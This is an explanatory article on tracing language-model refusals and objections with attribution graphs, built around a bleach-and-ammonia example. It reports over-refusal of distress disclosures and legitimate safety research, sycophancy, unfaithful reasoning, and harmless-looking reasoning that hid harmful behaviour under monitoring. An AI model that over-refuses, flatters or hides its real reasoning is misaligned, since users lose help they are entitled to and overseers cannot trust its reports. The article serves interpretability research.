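# Tracing an AI model's objection to its causal features with attribution graphs

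## Objections, surface cues and substance

An attribution graph maps the internal steps by which a language model produces one token, a small piece of text. Researchers at Anthropic introduced the method in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes how to build these graphs. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses them to study several behaviours, including refusals, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model at the time.

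In one case the researchers asked for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, and the model declined. Declining was sensible because mixing the two produces chloramine, a toxic gas, but the text of the refusal does not show whether the model declined for that reason. It may have combined the two names, arrived at something like "poisonous mixture", and refused because of that. Or the request may only have resembled others that training had taught it to turn down, with the chemistry playing no part. The model does write an advertisement for either product on its own, so neither "bleach" nor "ammonia" alone triggers the refusal, but the pair of words could still trigger it without the model working out the danger.

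### What counts as an objection, a cue and a reason

An objection is an output in which a model declines, withholds help or states disagreement, with or without giving a reason. Researchers have studied refusal, or declining the request, more than any other kind, but models also object without declining. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, gave six models prompts that told them to keep value considerations out of their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 did the task while openly challenging the instruction on 17 of 100 prompts. GPT-5 more often rejected the framing and withheld the content, which it did on 16 of 100 prompts. The other four models together resisted in either way once in 400 responses.

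A surface cue is a property of the prompt's wording or format that could trigger an objection whatever the situation is. It can be an alarming word, a marker that opens a turn of dialogue, or a hint that somebody expects an objection. Cues need not sound dangerous. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) takes the harmful requests used in safety training, removes the explicitly harmful words, and calls the remaining phrasing a refusal trigger. Harmless requests that a model wrongly rejected lay closer to these triggers, in the model's internal activity, than harmless requests that it accepted did.

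Substance means the facts that would justify the objection, such as the fact that two named chemicals make a toxic gas when mixed. It can stay the same when the wording changes, and it can differ between messages that use the same words. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on social-media posts in which people disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Such posts share vocabulary with dangerous requests, but their writers are typically expressing distress, and suicide-prevention guidance calls for continued engagement with them. Phi-4-mini, a small open model, refused or otherwise failed to engage with 20.9% to 28.4% of the posts, depending on the dataset, and Llama 3.1 8B did so with 9.5% to 18.9%.

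The distinction is hard to draw when a user states a harmful purpose and then asks an ordinary question. Researchers at Anthropic have traced a model that withholds the correct answer to a multiple-choice question under these conditions. The stated purpose is both wording and fact, since it is a sentence in the prompt and, if the user means it, perhaps the most important fact about the situation. Innocent purposes also cause difficulty. Anthropic reports in the system card released with Claude Opus 4.6 that the model sometimes turned down legitimate safety research when users explained at length why their request was legitimate, because people attempting misuse often do the same. A reasonable way to decide such cases is to vary the sentence and the purpose separately. If the objection persists after a complete rewording of the purpose, and disappears when the original sentence occurs only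 as a quotation in a story, it rests on the purpose.

The system prompt is text that a developer (the company that trained the model) or an operator (a company that builds a product on it) places before the conversation. If it invites the model to disagree, any objection that follows might be due entirely to the invitation, which would then be a surface cue. But the invitation might also lead the model to voice an objection it would otherwise have withheld, and the content of that objection could still rest on substance. Researchers can check by keeping the invitation and making the plan under discussion harmless. If the model still objects, it is responding to the invitation.

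A missing objection is also weak evidence of what a model considered. DeepSeek-R1 was the only model in Jalal-Kamali's study whose responses included its reasoning. Given the opposite instruction, to leave values out, it never resisted, but it raised the concern in its reasoning on 83 of 100 prompts and set it aside every time. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) examine how a persona modifies an assistant's response, and they make it at least plausible that system prompts shape replies through traceable internal steps. Anthropic asks readers to treat those results as preliminary.

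### Why the model's own explanation is not enough

The reason a model gives for refusing, whether prompted or not, may not show what caused the refusal. A model that answers directly can be nearly committed to refusing before it writes any part of a reason. Claude 3.5 Haiku's training leads it to begin refusals with "I apologize", so writing "I" as the first word almost commits it to refusing. The model generates its explanation afterward, and the cues that triggered the refusal can shape that explanation too.

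Many newer models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer, but this text can be a poor guide to what caused the answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which biased prompts changed a model's answers without a corresponding change in its written reasoning, and others in which models did not use their own reasoning when they answered. Models trained while developers monitored their reasoning have also produced harmless-looking reasoning alongside harmful behaviour. Using attribution graphs, Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes worked backwards from an answer the user had suggested while its text looked like a calculation. A model may also withhold its reasoning. When Jalal-Kamali gave GPT-5 100 prompts asking for the reasoning behind an answer, it gave the answer but withheld the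 reasoning on 99 of them.

Stated reasons need checking against other evidence, though none of this means that they are usually false. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) argues that in critical domains, developers should offer a chain of thought as an explanation only together with tests of its validity.

### The parts of a language model

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers revises in turn. Each layer computes its contribution from the current numbers and adds it to them. Researchers call this running total, which passes from the first layer to the last, the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the list for the last token into a score for every possible next token. It then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats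 the process.

Each layer has two main kinds of component, attention and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between token positions. The MLP processes the information at each position separately, using many simple units called neurons. In the cleaning request, attention has to bring information about "bleach" and "ammonia" to the same position before any MLP can respond to the combination.

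Researchers' attempts to read a model neuron by neuron mostly failed, because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues give the usual explanation, superposition, which is that a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts.

To separate concepts that a model spreads across many neurons, researchers train a second network to re-express the model's activity in new units called features, only a few of which are active at any moment. A researcher then reads passages on which a feature is active and labels it, for example, as "Texas" or "harmful request". The second network for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, and networks of this kind have around a hundred active at each token. The label is a person's summary of examples, and Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge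 that the notion of a feature "remains fuzzy".

Some studies use a coarser unit, a direction in the residual stream. Researchers find it by subtracting the model's average activations on harmless requests from its average activations on harmful ones. A single number then measures how strongly that direction is present on a new prompt.

Researchers intervene by changing a feature or a direction while the model runs and observing what follows. If *h* is the list of numbers at some position and *d* is a direction scaled to length one, ablation replaces *h* with *h* − (*h*·*d*)*d*, which has no component along *d*. Steering instead adds a chosen amount of *d*, giving *h* + α*d*. Jalal-Kamali did both to Llama 3.3 70B, which sometimes asked a clarifying question when it could have answered. The share of such replies was 40% without steering, 0% at the strongest negative setting and 86% at the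 strongest positive one. Ablation cut them from 21 of 50 replies to 9 of 50. Ablating a random direction left the rate almost unchanged. This control matters because any disturbance might alter what a model writes.

### What a trace has to supply

To show that an objection rests on substance, a trace has to identify the intermediate steps between prompt and objection, prove that the output depends on those steps, and give evidence that they represent the situation rather than its wording.

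Lindsey and colleagues illustrate the intermediate steps with a harmless example. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised the sentence or first identified the state as Texas. The graph showed features for Texas between Dallas and Austin, as well as a more direct path from Dallas to the answer. For the cleaning request, the equivalent intermediate step would be some representation of a toxic mixture, linking the product names to the refusal.

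A step on a graph is a hypothesis, because the graph describes an approximate copy of the model. It must be confirmed by interventions on the original model. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

Pushing a model into a behaviour by intervening on it does not show how the model gets there unaided. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, tested how a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ordinarily refuses. They cut the internal connections that build up its refusal direction, and the model's lean towards refusing harmful prompts, measured in log-odds, fell from 4.9 to −9.7. Restoring only the amount of the refusal direction at one layer, a single number, recovered 94.2% of that drop, which is good evidence that the model's refusals are ordinarily produced through that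 direction.

The results were different for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Steering along a sycophancy direction lowered mean scores from 80.2 to 38.7. But replacing only the component along that direction accounted for less than a third of the natural difference between sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies, so most of that difference arose in some other way.

Evidence about the situation is the hardest to obtain. A "harmful request" feature that demonstrably causes a refusal shows that the model classed the request as harmful, but not why. In the cleaning example, both histories could pass through the same feature. Goel and colleagues computed a refusal direction from general harmful and harmless instructions, leaving out anything about suicide or self-harm. The direction still predicted which disclosures a model would refuse, and it contributed to the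 refusals. An internal signal for refusal can therefore be real and causal even when nobody has asked for anything harmful.

Internal signals can also reflect the prompt. Before steering Llama, Jalal-Kamali trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to predict which requests would draw a clarifying question. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.87, where 0.5 is chance. A similar probe on a far smaller model, which had written none of the replies, reached 0.72, because some prompts were more ambiguous than others. Part of the first probe's accuracy therefore came from differences between the prompts rather than anything specific to Llama.

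This is why a trace needs to be paired with controlled changes to the prompt, and it may also be why examining a model's internals does not always help. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents could predict the effect of prompt edits on a model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations predicted no better than agents that only read the transcript.

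### What researchers have traced so far

Published attribution graphs cover refusals of harmful requests, answers that a model withholds, a motive that researchers trained into a model, and the steps behind a model's stated reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from that quarter.

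A search up to early December 2026 found no published attribution graph of a reasoned objection to an instruction from a developer or an operator, though the long release documents of the newest models could contain one. Models do make such objections, but the reports cited here describe only behaviour. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 objects unusually strongly to a rule that lets operators present it under another persona without identifying it as Claude. Jalal-Kamali's counts of models challenging the instruction to leave values out are also behavioural evidence, since the steering experiment concerned Llama's clarifying questions.

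The nearest case with internal evidence is in the Opus 4.6 system card. A user asked the model to help disguise test prompts so that another model could not tell it was being evaluated. The purpose was to make evaluations more realistic, but Opus 4.6 declined, saying, among other things, that the work was deceptive and would undermine safety evaluations. Anthropic did not publish a graph of this refusal. It examined the active features and the output of an activation oracle, a model it trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. Features for harmful and deceptive behaviour were active on the request itself, before the reply began, and Anthropic concludes that the model genuinely perceived the task as harmful. It also attributes refusals of this kind to "over-indexing on linguistic patterns". Both can be true, since a model can sincerely misclassify a request because of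 how the user phrased it. A list of active features does not show which words or facts produced the classification.

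## How an attribution graph is built

An attribution graph shows how a model's active features affect one another, which a list of those features does not. To build one, Ameisen and colleagues train a second network to reproduce the output of the model's MLPs using features. They use this network to build a version of the model for a single prompt, calculate how strongly each feature affects later ones, prune the graph to a readable size, and check what remains by intervening on the original model.

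### The cross-layer transcoder

A transcoder learns to reproduce an MLP's output from the MLP's input, using features. In 2024 Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, traced circuits with transcoders whose features each contributed to a single layer. Ameisen and colleagues changed the design so that a feature can contribute to the MLP output of its own layer and of every later one, and called the result a cross-layer transcoder (CLT).

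The CLT has an encoder, which sets how active each feature is, and a decoder, which turns the active features back into MLP outputs. At layer ℓ the encoder multiplies the residual stream *x*(ℓ) by a matrix *E*(ℓ) and applies a threshold:

*a*(ℓ) = JumpReLU(*E*(ℓ) *x*(ℓ))

The entries of *a*(ℓ) are the activations of that layer's features. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds the feature's threshold and replaces it with zero otherwise. The decoder then adds up the contributions of all features at that layer and the earlier ones:

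*ŷ*(ℓ) = *D*(1→ℓ) *a*(1) + *D*(2→ℓ) *a*(2) + … + *D*(ℓ→ℓ) *a*(ℓ)

Here *D*(2→ℓ) is the matrix through which the features of layer 2 write to layer ℓ, and *ŷ*(ℓ) is the CLT's reconstruction of the real MLP output *y*(ℓ).

Training minimises the sum of two losses:

reconstruction loss = Σ ‖*ŷ*(ℓ) − *y*(ℓ)‖², summed over all layers

sparsity loss = λ Σ tanh(*c* · ‖*D*ᵢ‖ · *a*ᵢ), summed over all features in all layers

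The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between the copy and the original. The sparsity loss keeps the number of active features low. The function tanh rises from zero and levels off at one, so each strongly active feature adds about λ to the loss, and the sparsity loss is roughly proportional to the number of active features. ‖*D*ᵢ‖ is the combined size of all of feature *i*'s decoder weights. Without it, training could lower the sparsity loss by shrinking the activations and enlarging the decoder weights to match. Researchers choose λ and *c* by hand, and a higher λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, add a third term that penalises "dead" features, which never become active.

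Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) make the graphs shorter because their features can write to several layers. Models often carry and strengthen the same signal across many layers, and a per-layer transcoder needs a separate feature for it at each one. When an 18-layer test model was given the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a path of seven steps, all of them Copenhagen features. The CLT collapsed these into features at layer 1.

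The drawback of this convenience is that the copy's chain of causes is no longer the model's own. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforced each other over several layers. The CLT's graph showed none of this. A model might come to refuse in a similar way, with a weak signal of harm and a weak tendency to refuse strengthening each other, and a CLT graph could show that as a single step.

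### A copy of the model for one prompt

Once the CLT is ready, researchers can replace every MLP with its reconstruction and run the rest of the model as usual. This replacement model is too inaccurate for studying a particular refusal, because each layer's errors carry into the next. The best version for the 18-layer model predicted the same most likely next token as the original on half of the test prompts.

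Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model, valid for only one prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record its internal activity. They then fix two things at their recorded values: the attention patterns (the weights with which each position draws on earlier positions) and the normalisation denominators (the numbers by which the model rescales its activity before each component). Finally, at every layer and position, they add a constant equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the CLT's reconstruction.

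With these corrections, the copy's output matches the original's exactly. The corrections guarantee this match even for a badly trained CLT, where they would just be larger, so the match is not evidence that the copy reaches its output in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a curve at one point and drifts away from it elsewhere. An explanation depends on mechanistic faithfulness, the degree to which the copy responds to interventions as the original does.

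Freezing so much is useful because it makes the copy almost linear. The only non-linear operations left are the features' thresholds, so researchers can break the input to any feature into separate contributions that add up.

The trade-off is that the graph shows the information that attention carried from "bleach" to a later position, but not why attention drew on "bleach". A later extension called QK attribution addresses this. In one of the paper's own examples, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", but the word "National" has almost no influence on that answer in the graph. The researchers suspect that the word matters mainly by steering attention, which the graph leaves out.

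### Nodes and edges

A graph has four kinds of node: the prompt tokens, the active features, the error nodes that hold the corrections, and the possible output tokens. A feature that is active at two positions counts as two nodes. In the largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an average of 235 features are active per token, so a 20-token prompt gives several thousand nodes. The open library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) implements the method. By default, it includes the ten most likely next tokens as outputs, or fewer if fewer are enough to cover 95% of the probability.

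An attribution graph has no nodes for inactive features. If part of a prompt suppresses a feature that would otherwise have led the model to refuse, the graph for the resulting helpful answer omits that feature unless a researcher already suspects its role and adds it by hand. Attribution graphs are therefore better suited to explaining why a model objected than why it did not.

The edge from a source *s* to a target *t* has the weight

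*A*(*s*→*t*) = *a*(*s*) · *w*(*s*→*t*)

where *a*(*s*) is the activation of the source on this prompt and *w*(*s*→*t*) is the amount that one unit of that activation adds to the target's input. To obtain *w*, the method adds up every linear route from the decoder of the source to the encoder of the target, whether the route stays at one position or passes through the frozen attention. A single backward pass through the model, starting from the target, gives the weights of all its incoming edges at once. Earlier researchers switched features off one at a time and reran the model for each, which was slow even for small models.

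Because the copy is linear apart from its thresholds, a feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges:

*h*(*t*) = Σ *A*(*s*→*t*), summed over all sources *s*

If *h*(*t*) exceeds the threshold, the feature is active at that strength. If not, it is off.

The numbers in this example are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose a model refuses to write the advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, and its graph contains a "harmful request" feature. That feature receives 3.0 from a feature labelled "mixing makes toxic gas", 0.5 directly from each of two word features, "bleach" and "ammonia", and 1.0 from a feature that responds to the format of a dialogue. These inputs total 5.0, which is above the feature's threshold of 3.0, so it is active. The refusal output receives 4.0 from "harmful request" and 1.0 directly from the format feature, for a score of 5.0. The best opening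 for a helpful answer scores 2.0, so the model refuses.

In this example, each of the two words sends 2.0 to the gas feature, whose threshold is also 3.0, so the feature turns on only when both words are present. If a user asks about bleach alone, the gas feature stays off, "harmful request" receives only 1.5, and the refusal scores 1.0. The model then writes the advertisement, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does when a user names only one product.

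### Influence

Each edge covers a single step, but most routes from a prompt to a refusal have several. To measure a node's effect over all routes, Ameisen and colleagues divide the absolute value of each edge by the sum of the absolute values of all edges into the same target, so that the shares for each target add up to one. They put these shares in a matrix, also called *A*, with a row for each target and a column for each source.

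Multiplying this matrix by itself multiplies the shares along each two-step path and adds up the paths. *A*² therefore contains the strength of all two-step connections, *A*³ that of all three-step connections, and so on. The influence matrix is the sum over all lengths:

*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*

where *I* is the identity matrix. The series comes to an end because edges only run forward through the model, so no path can go round in a loop. A node's influence on the refusal is its entry in the refusal's row of *B*. If the graph has several outputs, the method averages over their rows, weighted by the probability of each output.

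In the constructed example, "harmful request" draws 0.6 of its input from the gas feature, 0.1 from each word and 0.2 from the format feature. The refusal draws 0.8 from "harmful request" and 0.2 from the format feature. Multiplying along the paths gives:

| Feature | Paths to the refusal | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| "harmful request" | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| "mixing makes toxic gas" | 0.6 × 0.8 | 0.48 |
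| dialogue format | 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 | 0.36 |
| "bleach" | 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 | 0.32 |
| "ammonia" | 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 | 0.32 |

The column adds up to more than one because the same path runs through several features. The values for the features where the example begins, the two words and the format, do add up to one.

A second constructed model has no gas feature. Each word sends 2.0 directly to the "harmful request" feature, and everything else is the same. That feature again receives 5.0, and the model refuses. If a user names only one product, the feature receives 3.0, which does not exceed its threshold, and the model again complies. Each word's influence is 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.32, and the format feature's influence is 0.36, as before.

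The two models give the same replies to these requests, and the words have the same influence in both, but only the first model has a step that represents the danger. Every path in an attribution graph begins at tokens or at an error node, so tracing a refusal back to "bleach" and "ammonia" is no evidence that it depends only on wording. The test is whether the path passes through a feature for the situation on its way to the output. In the first model, 48% of the influence takes that route, 16% goes from the words directly to "harmful request", and 36% comes from the format.

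Because the calculation takes absolute values, an edge that works against the refusal raises its source's influence as much as one that works for it. A node with high influence therefore doesn't necessarily support the output. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative, but that hides the opposition. Error nodes can also have a large share of the influence. If the 3.0 from the gas feature came from an error node instead, that node would have an influence of 0.48, and nobody could tell whether that part of the refusal concerned the chemistry.

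### Pruning, labels and supernodes

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Pruning ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the highest-ranked ones that together account for 80% of the total. It then scores each remaining edge by its share of the target node's input multiplied by the target's influence, and keeps the highest-scoring edges that together account for 98% of the total. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that these thresholds are arbitrary, and Harrasse and colleagues used 80% and 95%. With the default thresholds of 80% and 98%, pruning typically removes about 90% of a graph's nodes and 99.8% of its edges, while reducing the share of the model's behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%.

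The threshold determines how much of the graph a reader sees. For another acronym prompt, a node threshold of 95% left 236 nodes, 80% left 55 and 70% left 27.

In the constructed example, "harmful request", the gas feature and the format feature account for 72% of the summed influence, and adding either word would bring the total to 86%. A strict cut at 80% would remove both words, although the model would not have refused without them. In a real graph, with thousands of minor nodes, the cut falls much further down the list, but pruning may still remove a necessary node. A node's absence from a published graph therefore does not show that it played no part.

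Researchers then label the features by looking at the texts on which each one is active, the output tokens it makes more likely, and the features it connects to. Features near the input usually respond to a particular word, and those near the output usually make a particular word more likely. The features in between are harder to label, but they matter most for deciding whether an objection rests on substance.

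Researchers can easily mislabel a feature. Ameisen and colleagues found this when they studied two-digit addition, where they could check each feature on all 10,000 possible problems. Judging only from examples of text, they had taken one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5", but it actually responded to one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9. They expect labels to be even less reliable for refusals, where no such complete check exists. A feature that responds to the names "bleach" and "ammonia" together would be most active in warnings about toxic gas, so a researcher might well label it "toxic mixture".

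Such a pair feature does not prove that a model is ignoring the danger either, because a model that recognises dangerous mixtures in general probably needs features for particular pairs of products. Suppose a single feature reads product names directly and is active for two dangerous pairs, P with Q and R with S. A feature adds up its inputs and is active if the total exceeds a threshold. The swapped pairs, P with S and R with Q, have the same combined total as the dangerous pairs, so at least one of them must also activate the feature, even if both are harmless. Ameisen and colleagues use this argument to explain why a model that adds numbers needs intermediate features for particular pairs of digits. Whether a pair feature is part of an understanding of the chemistry depends on the later features it feeds. If features for quite different dangerous pairs all feed one later feature, that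 feature is a good candidate for representing the danger itself.

Finally, the researchers group features into supernodes to make the graph readable. In the acronym prompt, for example, three features were active on the word "Digital", each responding to the word in different contexts or with different capitalisation. Only the initial D mattered for the answer, so the researchers grouped them. They generally want the members of a supernode to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction. The edge between two supernodes averages the shares between their members, giving more weight to members that draw most of their input from outside the group.

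Grouping is necessary because CLT features are often narrower than the concept a researcher has in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Two refusals that look alike may also run through different "harmful request" features, and the claim that they share a mechanism then depends on a researcher's decision to group those features. The researchers tried to automate the grouping, but none of the automatic methods covered all the groupings they needed, so people still use their judgement to group features into supernodes.

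### Testing the graph on the original model

The graph describes the copy, so the researchers test it by changing features in the original model. They choose a feature or a supernode, give it a new activation, and calculate the resulting MLP outputs over a chosen range of layers. They then hold the MLP outputs at these values while the later layers run, a method they call constrained patching. Adding the feature's contribution at every layer while the model runs could count its effect twice, since a change at layer 2 may already cause part of the change at layer 3. Attention patterns stay frozen in these tests too, so the tests cannot reveal effects that work by redirecting attention.

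Some of these tests are nearly certain to succeed. An edge is a fixed linear effect of one feature on another, so with attention frozen, suppressing the source almost has to reduce the target by roughly the predicted amount. The informative results are the changes further along the chain, which Ameisen and colleagues call knock-on effects. In the cleaning example, suppressing the gas feature would lower "harmful request" almost automatically. If the model then also stops refusing, the test supports the rest of the chain in the graph.

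Hanna and colleagues tested such a chain in Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google. Like Claude 3.5 Haiku, it represents Texas on the way from Dallas to Austin. The researchers multiplied the Texas features by −4 and raised the California features, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, to ten times their usual strength. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%.

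Factors as large as −4 and 10 are common in this work. Switching a supernode off is often not enough to change the output, so researchers push it to a negative multiple of its original value. In the acronym study, reversing the supernode for "say a word with A in second place" had only a minor effect, and the researchers needed a factor of −5 to see a clear one. They suspect they have to overcompensate because their features capture only part of the real mechanism. They also tend to report the range of layers with the greatest effect. Both practices weaken the evidence that the model depended on a step at its ordinary strength.

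Results can also look more precise than they are. When the researchers suppressed the features for a final 6 in "36+59", Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the ones place. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

Interventions are needed even if the copy is perfect, because influence and dependence are different quantities. In the constructed example, removing a feature or a set of edges and adding up the remaining inputs gives these results:

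| What is removed | Input to "harmful request" | Score of the refusal | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 5.0 | 5.0 | refuses |
| the gas feature | 2.0 (off) | 1.0 | complies |
| the direct edges from both words | 4.0 | 4.2 | refuses |
| the format feature | 4.0 | 3.2 | refuses |
| the word "bleach" | 1.5 (off) | 1.0 | complies |

Without the gas feature, the input to "harmful request" falls to 2.0, below its threshold, and the refusal disappears. Without the direct word edges, the input falls only to 4.0. "Harmful request" stays active at four-fifths of its former strength, so it sends 3.2 to the refusal instead of 4.0. Together with 1.0 from the format feature, that is still more than enough to produce the refusal.

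The format feature has more influence than either word, 0.36 against 0.32, yet the model still refuses without it and does not refuse without "bleach". This is because the influence formula ignores thresholds. If the threshold of "harmful request" were 1.5 rather than 3.0, every figure in the influence table would stay the same. But removing the gas feature would leave an input of 2.0, which would be enough to activate "harmful request", and the model would still refuse. Researchers call this overdetermination, meaning that the gas feature alone is enough to activate "harmful request", and so are the other inputs together. Removing one cause at a time would then make it seem that neither matters. When a refusal might depend on both the chemistry and the wording, researchers have to remove the two separately and together.

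### Open tools and the models they cover

Only Anthropic can make these graphs for Claude, since it has not published the CLTs that it trained on its own models. For open models, whose weights anyone can download, Anthropic released circuit-tracer in May 2025, with a graphical interface on the website Neuronpedia. The library computes and prunes graphs and performs interventions, but it needs a set of trained transcoders for the model in question. For version 0.5.0, PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page lists the following sets, with model sizes in millions (M) or billions (B) of parameters:

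| Model | Type of transcoder |
|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | cross-layer and per-layer |
| Llama-3.2 1B | cross-layer and per-layer |
| GPT-OSS 20B | cross-layer |
| Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | per-layer |
| Gemma-3, 270M to 27B | per-layer |

The library can handle more models than these. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, announced that it works with any model in the widely used Transformers library if the user supplies a simple mapping of the model's parts. Someone still has to train transcoders for the model.

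Neuronpedia lets people generate graphs in a browser without writing code. In late 2025 it offered this for Gemma-2 2B and Qwen-3 4B, and it added Gemma-3 in January 2026. In April it began to offer graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that include interpretable attention nodes, developed by the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, according to *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026). These nodes include information about why attention moved from one position to another, which ordinary graphs lack. Neuronpedia also hosts newer models, but it does not offer graphs for all of them. Its releases for Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, for example, are sparse autoencoders, which find features in a model's activity but, unlike the transcoders used in this method, do not reproduce the computation of its MLPs.

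*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) describes an open library for training CLTs on other models. The team demonstrated it on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2 1B, and they pass the finished CLT to circuit-tracer to compute the graphs. Training on the Llama model, with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, took 17 hours on eight high-end GPUs. Storing the model's recorded activity for that run would have taken about 20 terabytes, but compression reduced this to about four. The compute needed rises steeply with size. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a CLT with two million features takes about 210 GPU-hours to train on Gemma-2 2B, and one with five million features takes about 3,800 on the 9B version.

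Anyone tracing refusals also has to check which version of a model the transcoders were trained on. Developers first pretrain a model on large amounts of text and then tune it to follow instructions, and much of its tendency to refuse comes from the tuning. The Gemma-3 transcoder sets cover both pretrained and instruction-tuned models. The library's demonstration for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2 2B uses transcoders trained on the pretrained version, so whatever the tuning added is more likely to end up in the error nodes.

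## How closely a graph matches the model

A local replacement model matches the original exactly because it includes corrections, so the match does not show how much of the original its features fail to reproduce. Ameisen and colleagues therefore tested the features and the graphs separately, mostly on their 18-layer research model.

### The method's own tests

Without the corrections, the copy picked the same next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts. The test was demanding because the researchers sampled passages of ordinary text and kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which removed the obvious ones. The test also differs from tracing a refusal, since the 18-layer model was only pretrained. Claude 3.5 Haiku does refuse, but its CLT is less accurate, with a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with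 11.5% for the 18-layer model.

Two scores measure how much of a graph runs through features instead of error nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens, with the rest starting at error nodes. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, averaged over the nodes with more weight on the influential ones. For the largest CLT on the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues report a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80, compared with 0.37 and 0.78 for per-layer transcoders. Even with the CLT, about 39% of the influence on the output starts at error nodes, which nobody can interpret.

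A graph can have a fairly good average score and still leave out the part that matters. In the constructed bleach-and-ammonia refusal, replacing the gas feature with an error node gives a replacement score of 1 − 0.48, or 0.52. All of the refusal's direct inputs come from features, as do 40% of the inputs to "harmful request", so completeness is (1 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.4) / 1.8, or 0.73. The graph's completeness would be almost as high as that of the real graphs, but it would contain nothing about the chemistry.

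Neither score measures whether the features affect the original model as the graph implies. To check this, the researchers ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured what changed in the original model. A feature's influence predicted the change in the output better than its direct edge to the output did, and both did better than its activation. For effects of one feature on another, the rank correlation between influence and measured effect was 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Influence is therefore a good guide to which features to test, but any particular step in a graph can still be wrong.

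The researchers also made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, and compared the results layer by layer. One layer later, the two sets of changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The squared error was about 0.4 of the squared size of the true change. The disagreement grew with each further layer, more in the size of the changes than in their direction. The researchers suspect that the frozen normalisation denominators cause much of this. A refusal may depend on a chain from a product name in the first layers to an apology in the last, and the graph's predictions are least reliable over distances like that. This is one reason Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight to effects on the model's actual output. They also fixed their labels and groupings before measuring any interventions, so they could not adjust them to fit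 the results.

Their estimate that graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts seems reasonable given these figures. Steps missing from a graph are especially hard to interpret. When Lindsey and colleagues looked for signs that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes in advance, they found features for the planned word in about half of the poems. In the others, either the model did not plan or the CLT had no feature for the word. Similarly, if the graph of a refusal contains no step for the danger, either the model did not use such a step or the CLT failed to capture it.

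### What a trace of an objection can miss

Ameisen and colleagues describe one refusal that they could not trace. The prompt asked for an office macro to find and steal passwords, and disguised the request with scrambled letters and scattered capitals. The model refused, and refusal features were active where its reply began. But almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, which have no incoming edges, so the graph doesn't show whether the model understood the words and recognised a request for malware or just reacted to the scrambling. Ameisen and colleagues think the CLT did badly because the prompt was unlike typical text. If so, graphs will tend to fail on disguised requests, where it would be most useful to know what the model understood.

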